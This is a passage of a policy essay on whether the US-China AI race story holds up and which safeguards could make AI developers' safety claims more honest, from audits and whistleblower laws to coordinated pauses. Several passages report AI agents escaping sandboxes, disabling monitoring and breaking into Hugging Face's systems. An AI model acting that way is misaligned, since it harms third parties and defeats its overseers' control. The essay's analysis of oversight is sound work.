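American intelligence has also underestimated the Soviet Union, so alarming estimates of a rival are not always wrong. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably test an atomic bomb in 1953, but they tested one in August 1949. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that after the missile gap, American officials had underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments for most of a decade.

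### Is China racing?

American arguments for building AI faster usually combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that China is racing to build AGI, that it is close behind, and that caution in the United States would let it win.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, is the best-known critic of the first claim. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He argues that American companies are racing to AGI, mostly against one another.

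Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written in spring 2026 by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, sets out much of the evidence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project probably would. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

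A country can compete hard without a plan to build superintelligence. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a few companies and the other between two superpowers. McBride, in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, worries most about China's use of AI across its economy, which the AI+ Initiative promotes. On this view, a plan that never mentions AGI could still help China overtake the United States.

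Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem but that bans on advanced chips were. Beijing's published plans also would not mention a secret AGI project if it had one.

There is strong evidence that China competes in AI, but only weak evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published a plan subtitled "Winning the Race", a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

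### Is it close behind?

China's best models are good but trail America's. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index published by Artificial Analysis. The top Chinese model that anyone can download, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), which relies on Xiaomi's figure. The gap of about 12 points does not translate directly into months of delay, and an unreleased Chinese model could be better. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as doggedly in pursuit, sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further away.

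*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. When DeepSeek released a strong, apparently cheap model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". Later analysis suggested that a simple projection of existing trends could have predicted the model's performance, and researchers still dispute its reported training cost. The paper warns that leaders who wrongly believe a race is close may take risks that make catastrophe more likely, as Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts.

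Computing power is another measure. UTS (2025), an Australian university, reports that American export controls have slowed the training of Chinese models, but that China now has the world's second-largest stock of computing power, according to official figures. China could therefore narrow the gap if it learns to produce better chips, which a forecast based only on today's models might miss.

### Would caution let China win?

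Only the third claim bears directly on safety. Whether it is true depends on how long the delay lasts, how large the lead is, and whether coming second is a disaster. With a hypothetical eight-month lead, the United States would still be five months ahead after a three-month delay, but well behind after a two-year halt if China carried on. The follower may also slow down when the leader does, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader. Despite OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, the highest-scoring models were still American at the end of September.

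The case for hurrying is strongest if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would improve safety, because the country could use part of it for careful work. Race models partly support his argument, since a leader who is far ahead can take full precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed both that the government would use its lead this way and that China would not attack first.

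Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing fails if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, because a rival that expected to lose the race would have a strong reason to start a war first. The risk of war is greater still because the leading state could not credibly promise never to use its advantage, which is Fearon's other explanation for war. According to the Lowy Institute commentary, any advantage would probably not last, since Chinese developers could soon follow, as the Soviets did with the atomic bomb.

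Companies and officials have nevertheless used the claim against many kinds of regulation:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors".
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".
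- In 2025 OpenAI's proposals for the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the company has also used the race to argue against copyright rules.
- In August 2026 Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Some of these claims went beyond the evidence. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman sought billions in public money for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". According to Transformer, one official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Like the Air Force in 1960, OpenAI stood to gain money if the government believed its account of a rival.

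The claim that the US is in a race with China can also support stricter rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for tighter controls on chip exports because of the danger that China will build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company that holds it, though both could be sincere. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a decisive race. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that the government let some chip sales to China resume around the time it published "Winning the Race".

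Urging caution can lead others to question a person's loyalty. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. In the Pentagon dispute, the government went further and labelled an American company a supply-chain risk.

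Advocates of caution can also accuse their opponents of complacency. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment say that "artificial intelligence is winning" the race, meaning that officials preoccupied with China are underestimating AI itself. But someone who dismisses the race story could also be complacent about China, as the CIA was about the Soviet bomb in 1949. Each side accuses the other of neglecting a danger that is hard to measure.

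### Trump's statements and the talks with China

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. President Trump rejected the idea within two days. Rendall and colleagues quote him as replying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that America would stay ahead of China "and all others". Axios reported that Trump considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needs.

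Trump's government then agreed to talk to China, the country he wanted to beat. On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* report that Trump said the next day that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

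The two governments use different names for the talks. Washington said both had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement of 26 September referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). This fits the view that China's leaders think of AI mainly as an economic technology, although they may simply have disliked an American slogan.

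The next exchange was due by November. Talks could reduce the risk that one country mistakes an accident for an attack. They will do less to settle who is ahead, because each government still has the reasons Fearon described for misstating its strength. To settle that question, each would need a way to check the other's claims.

### What satellites cannot count

An early Soviet ICBM needed a launch site large enough to photograph from space. Once satellites had covered the likely places, analysts could show that the missiles were not there. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", and even tests of models that researchers can run are imprecise.

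In one respect outsiders know more about Chinese AI than they did about Soviet missiles, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and anyone can test them. These tests show the minimum that a developer can do. Satellite photographs of data centres show their size and power supply, which allow a rough estimate of the maximum computing power a country could devote to a project. Between these limits, an alarmed official can always claim, as the Air Force did, that the missing evidence is hidden. Photographs cannot disprove the claim, because a data centre looks much the same whether its computers are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

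## Safeguards proposed or enacted, and the evidence for them

A developer that exaggerates may be exposed and penalized, while an honest one may lose sales or its lead. Safeguards can change any of these risks. Most American safeguards are voluntary promises, bills that Congress has not passed, or state laws that have been in force for less than a year. The best evidence on whether such safeguards work therefore comes from other industries.

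### Raising the chance of discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could compare a company's public statements with its internal test results. But the promises are voluntary, and each company can limit what its evaluators see or end the arrangement. Anthropic has already excluded some subjects, such as the design of its models. Outside access can reveal faults, and METR and Redwood Research used it to find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. No one yet knows whether it also makes a company's public claims more accurate.

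California may make outside evaluators compulsory. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies in September to recommend how the law could require them. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations of 18 November include independent testing against state standards throughout training, development and deployment. These proposals, which have not yet been adopted, would also let the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

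Illinois has gone further than California by requiring independent audits of compliance. Its law, SB 315, requires them every year from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. If developers write their own safety frameworks, as they do in California, a company could make the audit easier to pass by promising less in its framework.

California's audit laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. From January 2029, AB 1405 will let only registered auditors check a company's AI controls for compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or accept an audit if a financial interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible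 for the same matter at the company in the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, who must report funding sources that bear on their independence.

A developer can avoid all this by not commissioning an audit. SB 813 gives developers a modest incentive to commission one, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm must treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive. A developer could still ask for a narrow audit that leaves out its weakest area, but the auditor's report must state the audit's scope and limits, so a careful reader would notice the omission.

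The bigger problem is who pays the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor still has some influence over the audit's findings, much as bond issuers may have had over credit ratings.

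Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy by randomly moving about half of 473 plants to a different system. It assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Later it also based part of the auditors' pay on accuracy. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

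The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model is safe. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that the same kind of auditors report more honestly when the company they audit does not control their income. California has not adopted this system for AI.

### Rules for announcing results

Test organisers could make published scores harder to inflate, without any new law, by using held-out tests, whose problems they keep secret so that developers cannot train models on them. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, although the most advanced ones barely dropped. A developer that funds a test may still get access to its problems. OpenAI funded the mathematics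 benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, did not disclose this until OpenAI announced the score of its o3 model.

Testing every model with the same harness would stop developers from gaining an advantage through special software or extra computing time. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes a score obtained this way, but OpenAI could still advertise the higher result from its own tools. An embargo would make developers wait to announce a result until someone else had checked it. Unless there is a penalty for breaking it, an embargo favours whoever announces first. The dispute over the Olympiad scores illustrates this risk.

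Another rule, from medicine, is to declare a test before running it. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register their trials and main outcomes in advance, and only two of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit. Other changes may have contributed to the drop, such as better existing treatments that were harder to improve on. But registration also made it harder for researchers to search their results for a success and present it as their original aim.

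An AI developer could register the benchmark, the harness and the number of model versions it planned to test before testing began. Readers would then know whether a score came from the only attempt or was the best of 27. A developer could evade this by running trials privately first, so registration would work best for tests that only an outside body can run.

### Raising the cost of a false claim

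California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not misstate how far they follow their own safety frameworks. The law's text, reproduced by AGORA, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller ones that break the ban don't face this fine.

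A penalty deters exaggeration only if its expected size exceeds the gain, so a $1 million fine cannot by itself deter a false claim worth more than that, even if discovery is certain. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Repeated violations and bad publicity would add to a company's losses.

The law also penalises developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write undemanding ones. Developers may loosen a framework at any time if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. They can also comply by accurately describing weak precautions, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticises the law for making companies describe what they do rather than prove that it works.

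There is little evidence so far on whether SB 53 makes statements more accurate. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In November the Carnegie Endowment published a review of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which calls it a "critical first step" that should produce evidence for later policies. The review recommends stronger evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. One of its 13 writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, so even experts on these rules may not stay independent of those they study.

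New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include making false statements. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasts the Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents with California's 15 days. Higher fines for repeat offenders help, but even these are small compared with the revenue of the largest developers.

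These state laws may not last. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, partly to keep pace with China. The order also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that keep such laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block state laws, but Congress could override them.

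Older laws may prove more powerful than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' cyberattacks, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking consumer protection law by misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack resulted from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

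Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Unlike a fixed fine, an order to surrender profits grows with what the company gained. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, which may be hard to prove because the state will have to show that OpenAI's promises were misleading, not only that its precautions failed.

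Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging, among other things, deceptive trade practices over the safety of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state has since asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. If the court agreed, the lawsuit would lead to closer checking of OpenAI's future claims.

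Federal enforcement against AI washing has mostly caught simple lies about the use of AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that human workers did almost all of this work. Company records can usually show whether such claims are true, but a claim that a real and capable model is "safe enough" is much harder to prosecute.

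Companies that sell shares to the public face stricter rules. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who sue over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement for an offering do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company can reduce or avoid damages by showing that something else caused its shares to fall. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis.

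A company can reduce its liability for what its prospectus says by making its boldest claims elsewhere, though other laws against securities fraud still apply. It can also hide an important warning among dozens of routine ones. The length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus suggests that liability leads companies to disclose risks, but not necessarily in a way that investors can use. The law compensates people who lose money on shares, so someone harmed by a dangerous model would have to rely on a different law.

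### Lowering the cost of candour

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

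SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late amendments also removed contractors from the protection. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics complained such changes had weakened the law. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not mention journalists or independent evaluators.

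The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest federal proposal because it would protect people who warn about dangers that are not yet illegal and do not reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The bill is still pending. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. In June, he proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes.

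The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower must prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. But it protects reports of legal breaches, so a report about a dangerous design that breaks no rule may not be covered. It also offers little to an engineer in San Francisco, whose dismissal would normally fall under American law.

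| | California SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who it covers | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Substantial and specific danger, security flaws, or breaches of federal AI law | Breaches of EU law |

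Legal protection may help whistleblowers less than intended. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies from retaliation for reporting fraud. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in its first three years, only 3.6% of those who complained of retaliation won at the initial stage. Some complaints were probably weak, but Moberly also blamed officials who read the law's protections too narrowly. SB 53's limited definition of a covered employee could cause the same problem. Financial rewards, which Grassley's bill does not offer, may be a better incentive, since Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed more frauds in healthcare, where they could earn a reward.

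Companies need a reason to be candid too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer discovers that its agents have broken into another company's computers. Reporting it will cost 50 in lawsuits and lost sales. If the developer hides it, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out, which would cost 150, so hiding it costs 30 on average and is cheaper than reporting it. Reporting would become cheaper if an audit system raised the chance of discovery to 40%, which would raise the average cost of hiding it to 60, or if a rule reduced the cost of reporting to 25.

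SB 53 does little to change this calculation. Developers must file confidential reports of "critical safety incidents" with the state, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause injury or catastrophic harm. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, though other developers may have had them too. Reuters notes that companies often disclosed break-outs weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had discovered them. OpenAI published its own disclosure rules in September 2026, but it can change them.

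### How aviation collects bad news

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works in four steps:

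1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe, including the person's own mistakes.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may telephone for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person and return the part of the form with the name on it as proof of the report.
3. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.
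4. Anonymous reports go into a public database that airlines, regulators and researchers can search.

The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have sent the report within 10 days and have had no violation in the past five years.

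NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent any of them. That is good evidence that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient and do not fear punishment, but weaker evidence that the reports save lives. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airliners also gained better instruments, including devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

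The number of reports also does not show how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary. And a report achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport before an airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

Nothing quite like NASA's system exists for AI, and copying it would be difficult. Removing a name usually hides which of thousands of pilots made a mistake, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of a new model's behaviour might identify the company. NASA's system also excludes accidents, so the Hugging Face attack, which harmed another company, would probably not have qualified. An AI version would be most useful for earlier failures, such as a model that escaped its test environment but reached nothing outside the developer's network.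 A neutral body could warn other developers about these failures before the same flaw caused an attack.

### Removing the advantage of going first

If every developer slowed down together, none would fall behind. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Of these three measures, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Musk and Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Huang said unsafe laboratories should shut down and developers face enormous liability if their models cause damage.

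The proposal has no legal force, and agreeing with it on social media requires almost no sacrifice. A company could endorse a slowdown while continuing an unannounced training run. Coordination would therefore need a way to check who was training what.

Competing scientists have paused research together before. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous they were. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the halt until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules in February 1975. The halt covered a few kinds of experiment for seven months, in a field with little commercial money at the time. A pause in AI development would require developers to give up far more, possibly for much longer.

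On 29 September 2026 Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It also covers outside auditors, but it does not slow the companies down, and no one can enforce it. Its main value may be that journalists and investors can now ask each company whether it has done what it agreed to.

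Legislation could bind every developer at once. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce review them. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, though an evaluator might still be lenient to win the next contract. Evaluators who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

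Only the Commerce Department could then seek to stop the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold for deaths, injuries or damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on that scale, although the test concerns future risk. A developer could keep racing until the danger was severe and imminent, so the bill would reduce the advantage of going first only in an emergency.

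The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House in summer 2026. It is therefore disputed whether the bill is strong enough to justify overriding those state laws.

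Some rival proposals go much further. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently prohibit AI smarter than humans. That would remove the prize developers are competing for, at least in the United States. Representative Ted Lieu has introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on their own bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. None of these had become law by late November 2026.

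Without legislation, a joint slowdown might be illegal. American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could also lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to propose a truce in a price war with its only rival.

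Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action can deter useful and lawful cooperation. His examples range from sharing incident reports to pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing reports raises few antitrust problems if companies leave out prices and product plans, but a pause looks much more like a restriction on output. Felstead proposes official guidance and new legal protection, modelled on existing laws that help competitors share research and information.

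Such protection would need limits, because companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or delay a better product. A pause ordered by the government, or one that each developer decides on alone, would avoid this problem because it would not require an agreement between companies. However, a developer that pauses alone would lose the most ground to competitors.

### Objections and replies

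Disclosure could help rivals catch up. The rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted OpenAI's effort on the Millennium Prize Problems, so even a vague statement that something is possible can speed up a competitor. Companies could, however, disclose dangers without explaining how they built the model. Developers that redact trade secrets under SB 53 must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. A regulator could also receive the details in confidence. These arrangements reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a report that a model can carry out a new kind of attack also reveals how capable the model is.

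Liability could make companies say less about risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. California's lawsuit may strengthen that incentive by showing that a company's published safety findings can be used against it. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

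Lawmakers can require specific disclosures, so that withholding the information is also illegal. SB 53 does this for safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, but not for most near-misses. Lawmakers could also give limited immunity to companies that report a failure promptly, and keep the full penalty for those that hide one. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because a reckless company could then escape responsibility by filing a report.

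The last objection is that rules favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. Some evidence comes from a study by Garrett Johnson and colleagues of more than 27,000 websites after European privacy rules took effect in 2018. The websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. By the end of the year the overall effect had disappeared, though it persisted in advertising.

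Most AI safety laws address this objection by exempting smaller developers. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Concentration might even make a race safer, since firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues devote a larger share of their resources to safety when there are fewer of them. But it would also leave fewer rivals to expose a false claim.

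Exemptions carry a risk, because a small or efficient developer can build a dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below SB 53's computing threshold, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to act on its advice, and another such model could be released before it does.
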